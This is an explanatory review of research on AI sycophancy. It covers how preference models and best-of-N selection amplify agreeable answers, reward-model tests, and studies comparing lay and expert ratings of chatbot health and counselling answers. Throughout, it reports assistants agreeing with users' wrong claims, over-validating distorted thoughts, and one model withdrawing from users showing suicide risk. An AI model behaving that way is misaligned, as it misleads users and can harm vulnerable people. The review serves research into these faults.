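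The second judgement in this comparison comes from Claude Opus 4.5, applying criteria the researchers wrote, rather than from specialists. The researchers report that more than 95% of its classifications fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test because there are only four levels, and an error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate, which puts it in the risky group. The criteria also measure potential for harm, and many of the conversations with that potential may not have caused any. A counsellor who read them might consider some of the validation appropriate.

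### How a preference model learns to favour agreement

The usual formula for a preference model, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into a win rate, is known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer has a quality of 1.0 and an agreeable answer has a quality of 0.6. If raters cared only about quality, the agreeable answer would score 0.4 lower and win 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40%, of comparisons. If raters also enjoy agreement, and this adds 0.6 points to the agreeable answer's score, its total rises to 1.2. It then scores 0.2 higher than the candid answer and wins 55% of comparisons.

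The preference model is trained only on wins and losses. A 55% win rate implies that the agreeable answer should score 0.2 points higher, because the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45 is about 0.2, but it doesn't show that the answer was 0.4 points worse in quality and more than made up for this by agreeing. If the same thing happens across many questions, the model learns to add points for agreement in general, including on questions that no rater saw.

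Even a 55% win rate can matter, because developers use the score to select the highest-scoring answers. In best-of-N sampling, an assistant writes N answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the assistant writes the agreeable answer 20% of the time and the candid one 80%. If agreeable answers always outscore candid ones, the developer keeps a candid answer only when all N answers are candid, which happens with probability 0.8^N. The table shows how the share of agreeable answers among those kept grows with N, first in this extreme case and then when scores vary so much that many candid answers beat agreeable ones.

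| Answers to choose from | Agreeable answers always score higher | Scores overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 63% |

The last column assumes that the scores for each kind of answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, equal to the gap between the two averages. Selecting from 32 samples still triples the share of agreeable answers, because the highest scores come disproportionately from the group with the higher average.

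Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this effect (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

change in the share of agreeable answers = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 for an agreeable answer and 0 for any other, and U is the share of the assistant's ordinary answers that score no higher than the given answer. The covariance is positive if agreeable answers tend to rank near the top. In the extreme case above with four samples, agreeable answers are the top fifth of the ranking, so their average value of U³ is 0.738, against 0.128 for candid answers. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.738 − 0.128), or about 0.098. Multiplying by four gives an increase of 39 percentage points, from 20% to 59%, as in the table.

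Training has a similar effect. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for a high score. With the invented scores of 1.2 and 1.0, an assistant that starts with 20% agreeable answers ends with 23% if β is 1 and 65% if β is 10. If the assistant almost never writes an agreeable answer to a given question, training has little to amplify.

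Shapira and colleagues also show that a preference model can favour candid answers even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. The model's average scores depend on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer, so a few firm rejections of flattery can offset many mild preferences for it. Suppose that, in ten pairings of an agreeable answer with a candid one, raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeable answer are then slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so candid answers get the higher average score. This result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which it doesn't and the conclusion fails.

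### What preference datasets reward

The formula shows what would follow if raters preferred agreement, but not whether they do. The best-known early evidence that they do is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that Sharma also led. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

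*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers on measures of social sycophancy, including emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. In answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, GPT-4o labelled 38% of the preferred answers and 33% of the rejected ones as emotionally validating, and 58% and 54% as indirect. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants, validation was rare in both preferred and rejected answers (5% and 4%), but indirectness was again more common in preferred answers (47% and 41%). In both sets, preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

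Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. But the differences are small, and the labels don't show whether the validation was deserved. For example, someone who asks for advice after a bereavement may need sympathy, and a rater who prefers the sympathetic answer in that case isn't rewarding flattery.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study done at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues try to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They had a language model identify the claims in a user's message, label each one as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then place the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items, although the three had first discussed the cases they disagreed on. The researchers applied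 this method to three datasets of human preferences. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LMArena, collected votes from real users. Community Alignment samples annotators from five countries to capture a range of values.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
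| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the leaning weak because the first row exceeds the third by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. But a preference model learns nothing about agreement from ties, so the last row of the table, calculated from the other three, excludes them. Without ties, the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, slightly more often than in the invented example. Strong optimisation could enlarge a preference of that size. However, the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways, which limits the comparison with the example.

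In all three datasets, raters rightly favoured agreement when the user made a valid factual claim, by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3. Some of these figures may be based on little more than 100 comparisons, the researchers' minimum, so the exact sizes are uncertain. As the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

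Chatbot Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions, which may help explain the large figure for moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data will favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Such a rater may share the mistake in the prompt and prefer the answer that repeats it. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and choice of raters.

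A model could learn to be sycophantic even from raters who judge every case correctly. Users are often right, so these raters will often prefer the answer that agrees with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a preference model may then learn to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. In that case, better raters would not be enough, and developers would also need to collect more comparisons in which the user is wrong and the rater chooses the answer that corrects them.

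### Tests of preference models

Researchers can also test preference models, often called reward models, directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five publicly available reward models questions with known answers. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it already scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the model's scores favoured the suggested answer.

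| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, preferred the user's suggestion about 60% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. AllenAI's model almost always preferred the user's suggestion when it was right, but also did so more than half the time when it was wrong. Testing only on correct suggestions would have made AllenAI's model look like the best of the five.

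Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement and subtracting it. This simple method worked for some other faults, such as a bias towards long answers or against expressions of doubt. For sycophancy, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This may be because models learn to agree partly from cases in which agreement was right, which makes the bias hard to separate from the useful signal.

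Shapira and colleagues compared scores for complete answers to questions in which they had added a mistaken belief to the user's message. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most prompts, but favoured the endorsing answers on roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. These changes were in the direction their theory predicts, and they show that optimising for a preference model can make an assistant more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

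All these tests used questions with correct answers. Anthropic's researchers instead tested a preference model on the kinds of personal conversation that had earned high ratings from Claude's users. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a user who, for example, wanted a claim confirmed or asked what to do. The researchers chose the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer, such as a direct verdict on a value judgement that the user could have made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected among them using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

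The share of disempowering answers changed little as the researchers used this preference model to select from more samples. It should have risen if the model rewarded such answers as users' thumbs ratings did, and fallen if the model penalised them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the preference model doesn't reliably discourage disempowering answers, but also doesn't favour them as strongly as raw user feedback would suggest. Users' ratings and a developer's preference model can therefore reward different answers, presumably because the developer also trains the model on other judgements.

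This result is less certain than those on factual questions. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, which don't represent normal use. The grader sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference between them. It also gave different labels to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A preference model that scored the advice and ignored such phrases would look neutral on this test.

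### Sycophancy without human ratings

If human raters are the problem, developers could replace them with written rules and AI judges, an approach Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports. But AI judges can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, because they tended to make an automated judge prefer sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is modest given that the researchers picked these values to produce it, and randomly sampled values shifted agreement in both directions.

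*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the related point that reward models trained on such judgements can reproduce undesirable tendencies without making clear what drives them. It scores sycophancy as a separate criterion so that developers can see how much it contributes to the reward and subtract it. With a strong enough penalty, the three models tested became much less sensitive to whether users said they liked or disliked a text, although some sensitivity remained.

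An assistant can also become more agreeable after training has ended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases it broadly. Some sycophancy also predates any ratings. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the model families it tested were already sycophantic before post-training, when developers use feedback, and that later stages raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. A developer would therefore have to measure an assistant's sycophancy before and after training on user ratings to find out what the ratings contributed.

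## What do experts say about answers that laypeople like?

Specialists and laypeople often like the same AI answers, at least on health questions. When they disagree, specialists object mainly to factual errors, technical language and talk of diagnoses. Specialists rarely object to flattery, but researchers have hardly ever asked them about it.

The experiments on agreeable chatbots and the analysis of Claude's ratings compared users' views with those of Reddit users, crowdworkers or other language models. Research in medicine and mental health includes specialists' views, because doctors and therapists can read the same answers as members of the public.

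### Young people and health professionals in Norway

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, compared how 123 high-school students aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals judged answers to mental health questions. The professionals, who included psychologists, social workers and educators, work for ung.no, a Norwegian government website where young people can ask for advice anonymously. The researchers chose 36 questions that professionals had already answered on the site and had GPT-4 answer them too. Each participant read two questions with both answers, without knowing which came from GPT-4. They rated the answers from 1 to 7 and said which they would recommend.

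| Recommended | Young people | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 52% | 42% |
| The health professionals' answers | 19% | 35% |
| No preference, or one of each | 29% | 23% |

The young people clearly preferred ChatGPT and rated its answers higher for relevance and usefulness. The professionals showed no significant preference on any measure. These results do not show that the groups disagree, because the difference between their recommendations was not significant either (p = 0.13), and the professionals leaned slightly towards ChatGPT.

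A sample of 31 is too small to settle the matter. Even if the professionals had split in the same proportions as the young people, the test for a preference among them would have given a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups came closest to a significant difference in their ratings of how useful ChatGPT's answers were. The p-value was 0.013, and the researchers required 0.0125 because they were running four such tests.

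The two groups differed more clearly in their written comments, where 84% of the professionals mentioned at least one problem with the answers they read, compared with 49% of the young people. The table shows the share of each group that mentioned a given problem.

| Problem | Young people, about ChatGPT | Professionals, about ChatGPT | Professionals, about other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
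| Too factual | 9% | 23% | 6% |
| Too detailed or hard to process | 1% | 16% | 21% |
| Difficult words | 4% | 16% | 6% |
| Too general | 11% | 13% | 3% |
| Talk of medical diagnoses | 2% | 13% | 3% |
| Too much advice | 0% | 10% | 3% |

Each professional accounts for about three percentage points, so several of these differences reflect the views of only two or three people. The list doesn't include flattery or excessive reassurance. "Too factual" meant that an answer lacked warmth. Professionals were also more likely than young people to praise ChatGPT for validating or normalising the asker's feelings (26% against 5%). In this study, professionals were more likely to want extra warmth than to complain of too much.

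Some of the professionals' other complaints may reflect the rules they work under. One objected that an answer mentioned diagnoses, "which should not be done". Norwegian rules also typically prevent the site's staff from giving individual healthcare recommendations, a restriction that did not apply to ChatGPT. Young people most often praised ChatGPT's answers for their concrete, practical advice (43%, against 5% for the professionals' answers), so they may have preferred a kind of answer that the professionals were not allowed to write.

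The young people judged answers to questions that other people had sent in. To protect the young people, the researchers also left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse, so the study can't show how either group would judge answers in the most serious cases. The professionals did not point out any incorrect statements by ChatGPT, but nobody checked the answers independently.

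### A split over sleep advice

*ChatGPT vs. sleep disorder specialist responses to common sleep queries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that laypeople and sleep experts had opposite preferences between answers from GPT-4 and answers from sleep specialists. The researchers took 140 questions from the Korean Sleep Research Society's website and collected answers from both sources. Both groups rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

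| Average rating | Laypeople: ChatGPT | Laypeople: specialists | Experts: ChatGPT | Experts: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical helpfulness | 3.79 | 3.44 | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| Emotional support | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.33 | 3.01 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.14 | 3.94 | 4.15 |

Both groups were close to evenly split overall, with laypeople favouring ChatGPT (54.3%) and experts favouring the specialists (56.0%). Skjuve and colleagues cite the study as showing that professionals found the specialists more helpful, but the experts' average helpfulness ratings for ChatGPT and the specialists differ by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.109). The abstract's wording of this result is also unclear, so the table uses the only reading that fits the other figures.

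Laypeople rated ChatGPT 0.36 points more supportive than the specialists, and experts rated it 0.32 points more supportive. The experts still slightly preferred the specialists, so they presumably gave supportiveness less weight than the laypeople did.

The clearest reversal is in ease of understanding, where experts aren't necessarily the better judges. A layperson knows whether an answer seemed clear, while a sleep specialist has to guess how it would seem to someone without training. The layperson could still have misunderstood the answer, since a clarity rating doesn't test comprehension.

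ChatGPT's answers averaged 187 words and the specialists' 113. Laypeople may have rated ChatGPT's answers more helpful because they contained more information. Flattery is a less likely explanation, since the questions were requests for information about sleep.

### When specialists rate the chatbot as highly

In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), four urologists and two chatbots based on GPT-4 each answered the same 20 common patient questions about benign enlargement of the prostate. Five male volunteers aged 56 to 82, three of whom had been treated for the condition, ranked the six answers to each question from best (1) to worst (6). The chatbots' average rank was 2.6 and the urologists' was 3.9. Random ranking would give both an average of 3.5.

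Two other urologists scored the same answers against a key prepared by three specialists. They gave the chatbots' answers 4.5 out of 6 for accuracy and the urologists' answers 4.6, which was not a significant difference. They also rated the chatbots' answers as more complete (2.4 against 1.6 out of 3) and more empathetic (3.2 against 2.4 out of 5). The volunteers' empathy scores were similar, at 3.0 and 2.1. The expert scores give no reason to think that medically worse answers had misled the volunteers, although the two scorers agreed little with each other.

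For questions about the operation itself, the specialists gave the urologists 4.8 for accuracy and the chatbots 4.2, though this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.07). The volunteers favoured the chatbots on these questions as well. A patient without surgical experience can hardly tell which description of the operation is more accurate.

Robinson and colleagues compared the volunteers' preferences with the specialists' scores for particular qualities. They didn't ask the volunteers which answer was more accurate, or the specialists which answer they would prefer a patient to receive. A specialist could consider an answer accurate and complete but still think it too long for a worried patient.

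In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) sampled 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a site where licensed therapists answer the public, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers, without telling them that AI might be involved. Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful.

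Even so, the therapists were reluctant to recommend chatbots for more than general information, and often said they worried about incorrect or harmful content. Among all participants, 74% said they would rather get help from a human therapist than an AI. People may therefore rate a written answer highly without endorsing its source. The researchers had also checked every answer for harmful content before the survey, so the therapists' ratings can't show how often a chatbot would give a harmful answer.

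In a third comparison, specialists again shared the lay preference, but the design makes the reason hard to identify. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) compared two answers to a single question from a health forum. A physiotherapist's answer recommended a back care programme in about 55 words. ChatGPT's answer was about 290 words long, with numbered sections and instructions for specific exercises. About 89% of the 224 readers tended to rate ChatGPT's answer higher. Three physiotherapists also gave it higher scores for clinical accuracy and completeness.

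Everyone read the physiotherapist's answer first, and nobody saw answers of similar length from different sources. The 37% of readers with a health-related degree didn't differ significantly from the rest, perhaps only because the answers differed too much for training to matter.

#### Clinicians and a newspaper advice column

Length is a less likely explanation in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used experts' replies from the advice column of the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, which had a median length of 834 words. The researchers gave GPT-4 a set of earlier columns and told it to imitate their style in answering six readers' letters. They removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing from its replies, and 43 licensed clinicians, almost all of them psychologists, then compared these with the published ones.

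The clinicians gave the AI 3.46 out of 5 for scientific quality and the experts 3.21, a difference that wasn't significant. They rated the AI significantly higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05) and for its apparent drive to help (3.66 against 3.27). They guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time, so they are very unlikely to have favoured AI on principle. But one columnist had written about two-thirds of the published replies in the test, so the AI was compared with few human writers. The researchers also stopped recruiting before reaching their planned 64 participants.

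The clinicians gave much higher scores to replies that they believed an expert had written. For emotional empathy, they gave these replies an average of 4.12, compared with 2.42 for replies they attributed to AI. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as bias in favour of experts. However, the clinicians had to guess the author, so they may have attributed a reply to an expert because they already thought it was good. The urology volunteers also tended to think that humans had written the answers they preferred.

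An experiment with randomly assigned labels avoids this problem. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee to imagine receiving a reply to a medical message. They labelled some replies as written by a human, labelled others as written by AI and left the rest unlabelled, regardless of who wrote them. Labelling a reply as AI-written rather than human-written lowered satisfaction by only 0.13 points out of 5. The participants were mostly patients rather than clinicians, but the result suggests that much of the clinicians' gap may have had causes other than their beliefs about authorship.

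### When specialists reject the chatbot

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, which advises doctors on prescribing. They took 70 consecutive questions sent to the centre in 2023, almost all about individual patients, and gave them to GPT-3.5 in the original German. Three doctors with different levels of experience compared its answers with the centre's.

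| | 1 year's experience | 4 years' experience | 23 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the centre's answer | 69 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | 32 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 39 of 70 |
| Found an error in the centre's answer | 4 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

All three doctors overwhelmingly preferred the centre's answers, but they differed in how many errors they found. The most experienced, a specialist in clinical pharmacology, found the most in both sets, but the doctor with four years' experience found fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with one year. These results don't establish that error detection improves steadily with experience. The study had only one doctor at each level, and they may have applied different standards, because they sometimes counted missing information as an error.

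ChatGPT made some serious errors, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, a drug given with an antibiotic, as a sedative. A lay reader who didn't recognise the names would have no reason to doubt either statement. But no laypeople rated these answers, so the study can't show how many would have preferred them.

ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the centre's, but the extra length did not persuade doctors who could see the faults. The doctor with four years' experience rated the language of the two sets equally but still preferred the centre's answers in 68 cases. These results suggest that knowledge of the subject can outweigh an answer's polish.

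The doctors correctly identified ChatGPT's answers in at least 69 of 70 cases, even though the researchers had removed obvious clues, so their preferences may partly reflect a distrust of AI. They were also co-authors of the study. The centre's answers were a high standard for comparison, since staff typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on each one and a senior physician approved it.

#### Why the results differ so much

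The type of question may explain some of the difference between studies. Krichevsky and colleagues used questions from doctors with complicated patients, while Robinson and colleagues used common questions from patients. It also matters which humans the AI is compared with. According to Skjuve and colleagues, Singhal and others found that people preferred AI answers to those of general physicians, but not to those of specialists.

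Experts can also give worse answers than chatbots. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a comparison of answers about weight-loss surgery, reports that 17% of the experts' answers were incorrect or lacked key information, compared with 5% of the chatbots'. About 10% of the experts' answers and 3% of the chatbots' were potentially harmful or misleading. None of GPT-3.5's answers counted as incorrect, although the same model performed badly on the Hannover questions.

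Specialists do not always give better answers than AI to difficult questions. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study by Helgestad and others that, like their own, used clinicians' questions about medication. Its evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as good as or better than the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. Krichevsky and colleagues discount these results because the evaluators were neither independent nor blinded, but their own evaluators had similar limitations. All these models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

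### Faults in chatbot counselling

Experts who review counselling chatbots sometimes find a fault closer to sycophancy. *PsychEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI counsellors, cites research by Iftikhar and colleagues on "over-validation", in which a model indiscriminately agrees with a client's distorted thoughts. For example, a client might write that one mistake at work proves they are worthless. A counsellor can acknowledge the client's pain while questioning the conclusion. A model that accepts the conclusion may seem just as caring to the client.

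Other faults have little to do with agreeing with the user. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), two experts with psychiatric training judged answers from nine models, based on 500 counselling conversations. Their six criteria covered practical guidance and emotional response. They found that some models produced unsafe or emotionally misaligned answers. An emotionally misaligned answer may be cold rather than flattering, so this finding isn't direct evidence of sycophancy.

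A chatbot can also fail someone by withdrawing from the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) adapted clinical principles into guidelines for communicating with people at risk, then tested the open model OLMo-2-32b in conversations of several turns. The model became less likely to invite users to keep talking as they gave more signals of suicide risk. This goes against clinical best practice and may leave someone feeling dismissed or abandoned.

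Users might well approve of over-validation but would probably dislike being dismissed, so their ratings could help to reveal dismissiveness while hiding over-validation. These reviews don't include ratings from the people receiving the answers, so they can't confirm this. Young people may also judge serious cases differently from everyday ones. Skjuve and colleagues cite a study by Young and others in which young people preferred an adult mentor's advice about suicidal thoughts but favoured AI answers on less sensitive subjects.

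### Length, polish or flattery?

The table compares the main studies by who the lay raters were, what the specialists judged and whether length or presentation could explain the preference.

| Study | Lay raters | What specialists judged | Could length or polish explain the preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skjuve and colleagues | Readers | Validation, relevance, clarity, usefulness | Partly: young people praised clear, practical answers |
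| Kim and colleagues | Readers | Helpfulness, support, clarity | Yes: ChatGPT wrote more |
| Robinson and colleagues | Readers, some treated for the condition | Accuracy, completeness, empathy | Yes: the chatbots gave longer, fuller answers |
| Wang, Keedy and colleagues | Readers | Clarity, support, respect, professional acceptability | Yes: AI answers were longer and more positive |
| Schulz and colleagues | Readers | Accuracy, terminology, completeness | Yes: ChatGPT wrote about five times as much |
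| Franke Föyen and colleagues | None | Scientific quality, empathy | Less likely: both sources wrote in a similar style |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | None | Information quality, errors, language | No: the doctors preferred the shorter answers |

A longer answer may be better because it contains something the patient needs to know. In the urology study, the specialists called 53% of the urologists' answers incomplete, compared with 18% of the chatbots'. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers would have to compare answers that give the same advice in different numbers of words.

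In the patient survey by Cavalier and colleagues, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for how cared for patients felt. They also tended to be longer and more detailed. Physicians had reviewed them for accuracy beforehand, so the survey did not test whether patients prefer pleasant answers even when they are wrong. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a review of chatbots in orthodontics, similarly suggests that patients may prefer AI explanations because they seem comprehensive and easy to understand. It warns against treating this preference as evidence that an answer is correct or safe, and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

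None of the lay raters in the table had asked the questions themselves. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots*, Arbanas, Periša and colleagues (2025) had 89 psychiatric patients ask about their own disorders and medication. The patients were most satisfied with the psychiatrists, rating their information about the disorder 4.67 out of 5. They presumably knew when they were talking to a psychiatrist, so trust in the profession may have raised that score. The result still shows that people don't always prefer the chatbot when the question is their own.

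### What the specialists were not asked

In the comparisons, specialists notice some problems more readily than laypeople do, such as unsuitable talk of diagnoses. The pharmacology study also found factual errors that most laypeople would probably miss. Specialists also complain that difficult words and excess detail will bother readers, who may not mind them. The evidence is much weaker on whether specialists object to responses that please laypeople by agreeing with them.

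Empathy scales do not measure whether support is deserved. If a chatbot agrees with a client that they are worthless but expresses great sympathy, a clinician could call the answer emotionally supportive and still consider it harmful. So high empathy scores from clinicians don't show that they would approve of the whole answer. Wang, Keedy and colleagues did ask therapists whether each answer was professionally acceptable, which comes closer to measuring whether the answer was appropriate, but their main findings concern clarity, support and respect.

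The choice of questions also limits what the studies can show. Someone who asks how long recovery from prostate surgery takes, for example, hasn't given the chatbot an opinion to agree with. In *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, Wang, RW and colleagues (2026) reviewed 286 studies and found that the evidence came mainly from less urgent situations and requests for information. Only 30 of the studies focused on mental health. Mental health researchers sometimes remove sensitive questions or harmful answers for good reasons, but this also removes cases that specialists would be most likely to object to.

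Most of the paired comparisons also used single replies, but a model can reinforce a mistaken belief over a long conversation. Specialists who see only one reply can't tell whether its reassurance is a reasonable response to distress or one of many endorsements of the same mistaken belief. If a developer replaced lay raters with clinicians but kept the same questions and empathy scales, the clinicians might catch more factual errors but still reward over-validation.

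## Do people rate an answer differently when the problem is their own?

People often rate answers to their own questions differently than outsiders do, but they aren't always more lenient. In the most detailed comparison, which used conversations with a search assistant, the user nearly always gave the lower score when the user's and outsider's scores were far apart. However, the answers in that study had little occasion to flatter, and no study appears to have tested directly whether people rate flattery more highly when the problem is their own.

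Most of the lay raters in the health studies read answers to other people's questions, so those studies largely compared laypeople and experts who didn't have the problem themselves. To measure the effect of having the problem, researchers need raters with similar training, some of whom had the problem and some of whom only read about it. Developers of search tools and voice assistants were collecting such ratings before ChatGPT existed. They wanted to know whether paid annotators could stand in for users, because constantly asking users for feedback is intrusive.

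### Rating someone else's search

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected 1,131 conversations in Chinese. The 51 users, students and staff at a university, asked questions they actually wanted answered. One of 25 other people played the search assistant, looking things up online and replying as an AI system might. After each conversation, the user rated every reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine annotators in groups of three later rated a sample, trying to put themselves in the user's place. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 159 conversations.

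The annotators disagreed so much at first that the researchers had them revise their ratings. The annotators reread the conversations alone, then saw one another's scores, then met to discuss the remaining cases.

| Stage | Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | Conversations on which they matched the user |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% |
| After rereading alone | 0.18 | 31% |
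| After seeing the others' scores | 0.40 | 36% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | at most 38% |

After the discussion, the annotators agreed with one another almost completely but matched the user only slightly more often than before. Discussion can settle how to use a scale and draw attention to a fault that someone overlooked, but annotators can't learn from it what the user had hoped to find. They also got no better at ranking conversations. Given two conversations that the same user had scored differently, they put them in the user's order about 71% of the time, both before the revisions and after the discussion.

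Some of the mismatch is a trivial difference between "satisfied" (3) and "highly satisfied" (4). If we treat these as the same score, the annotators' first ratings matched the user's on 62% of conversations. But majority voting, the usual way to combine annotators' ratings, loses information. When two annotators gave the same score and the third gave a different one, the user agreed with the pair 48% of the time and with the third annotator 37% of the time.

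Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the user's and annotators' ratings differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower score in 29. Eight of these users thought the replies were too short to be useful, and three thought they were too long. Others complained that replies were off the point, one-sided, aggressive, badly organised, slow to arrive or out of date, and eight gave no reason. Some of these faults are hard to notice in a transcript, since a reader doesn't have to wait for a slow reply and may not know that information is out of date. An aggressive tone is visible in a transcript, but it may bother the person it was aimed at more than it bothers a reader.

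The annotators were harsher in the other four conversations. In one, the user suggested the same improvements as the annotators but still gave a high score, so a high score doesn't always mean the user missed a fault.

The 29-to-4 split probably exaggerates how strict users are. If the annotators gave most conversations a 3 or 4, a user could easily score two points below them but not two points above. These users were also looking for information, and someone who hasn't found it has reason to be dissatisfied. A person who wants to hear that they were right about a family quarrel might judge differently.

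The researchers also tried to predict which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying from ratings of the individual replies. The simplest model was right 86% of the time with the user's own ratings and 65% with the annotators' ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the annotators' ratings and also when users carried on or stopped was right 70% of the time, so users' behaviour added a little information that the annotators' ratings lacked.

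### Single replies and whole conversations

Annotators' ratings are much closer to users' when they judge only one reply. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked eight people to complete 30 set tasks with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The users rated each response on its own for half the tasks and the conversation up to that point for the other half. Annotators then listened to the recordings and gave the same kinds of rating.

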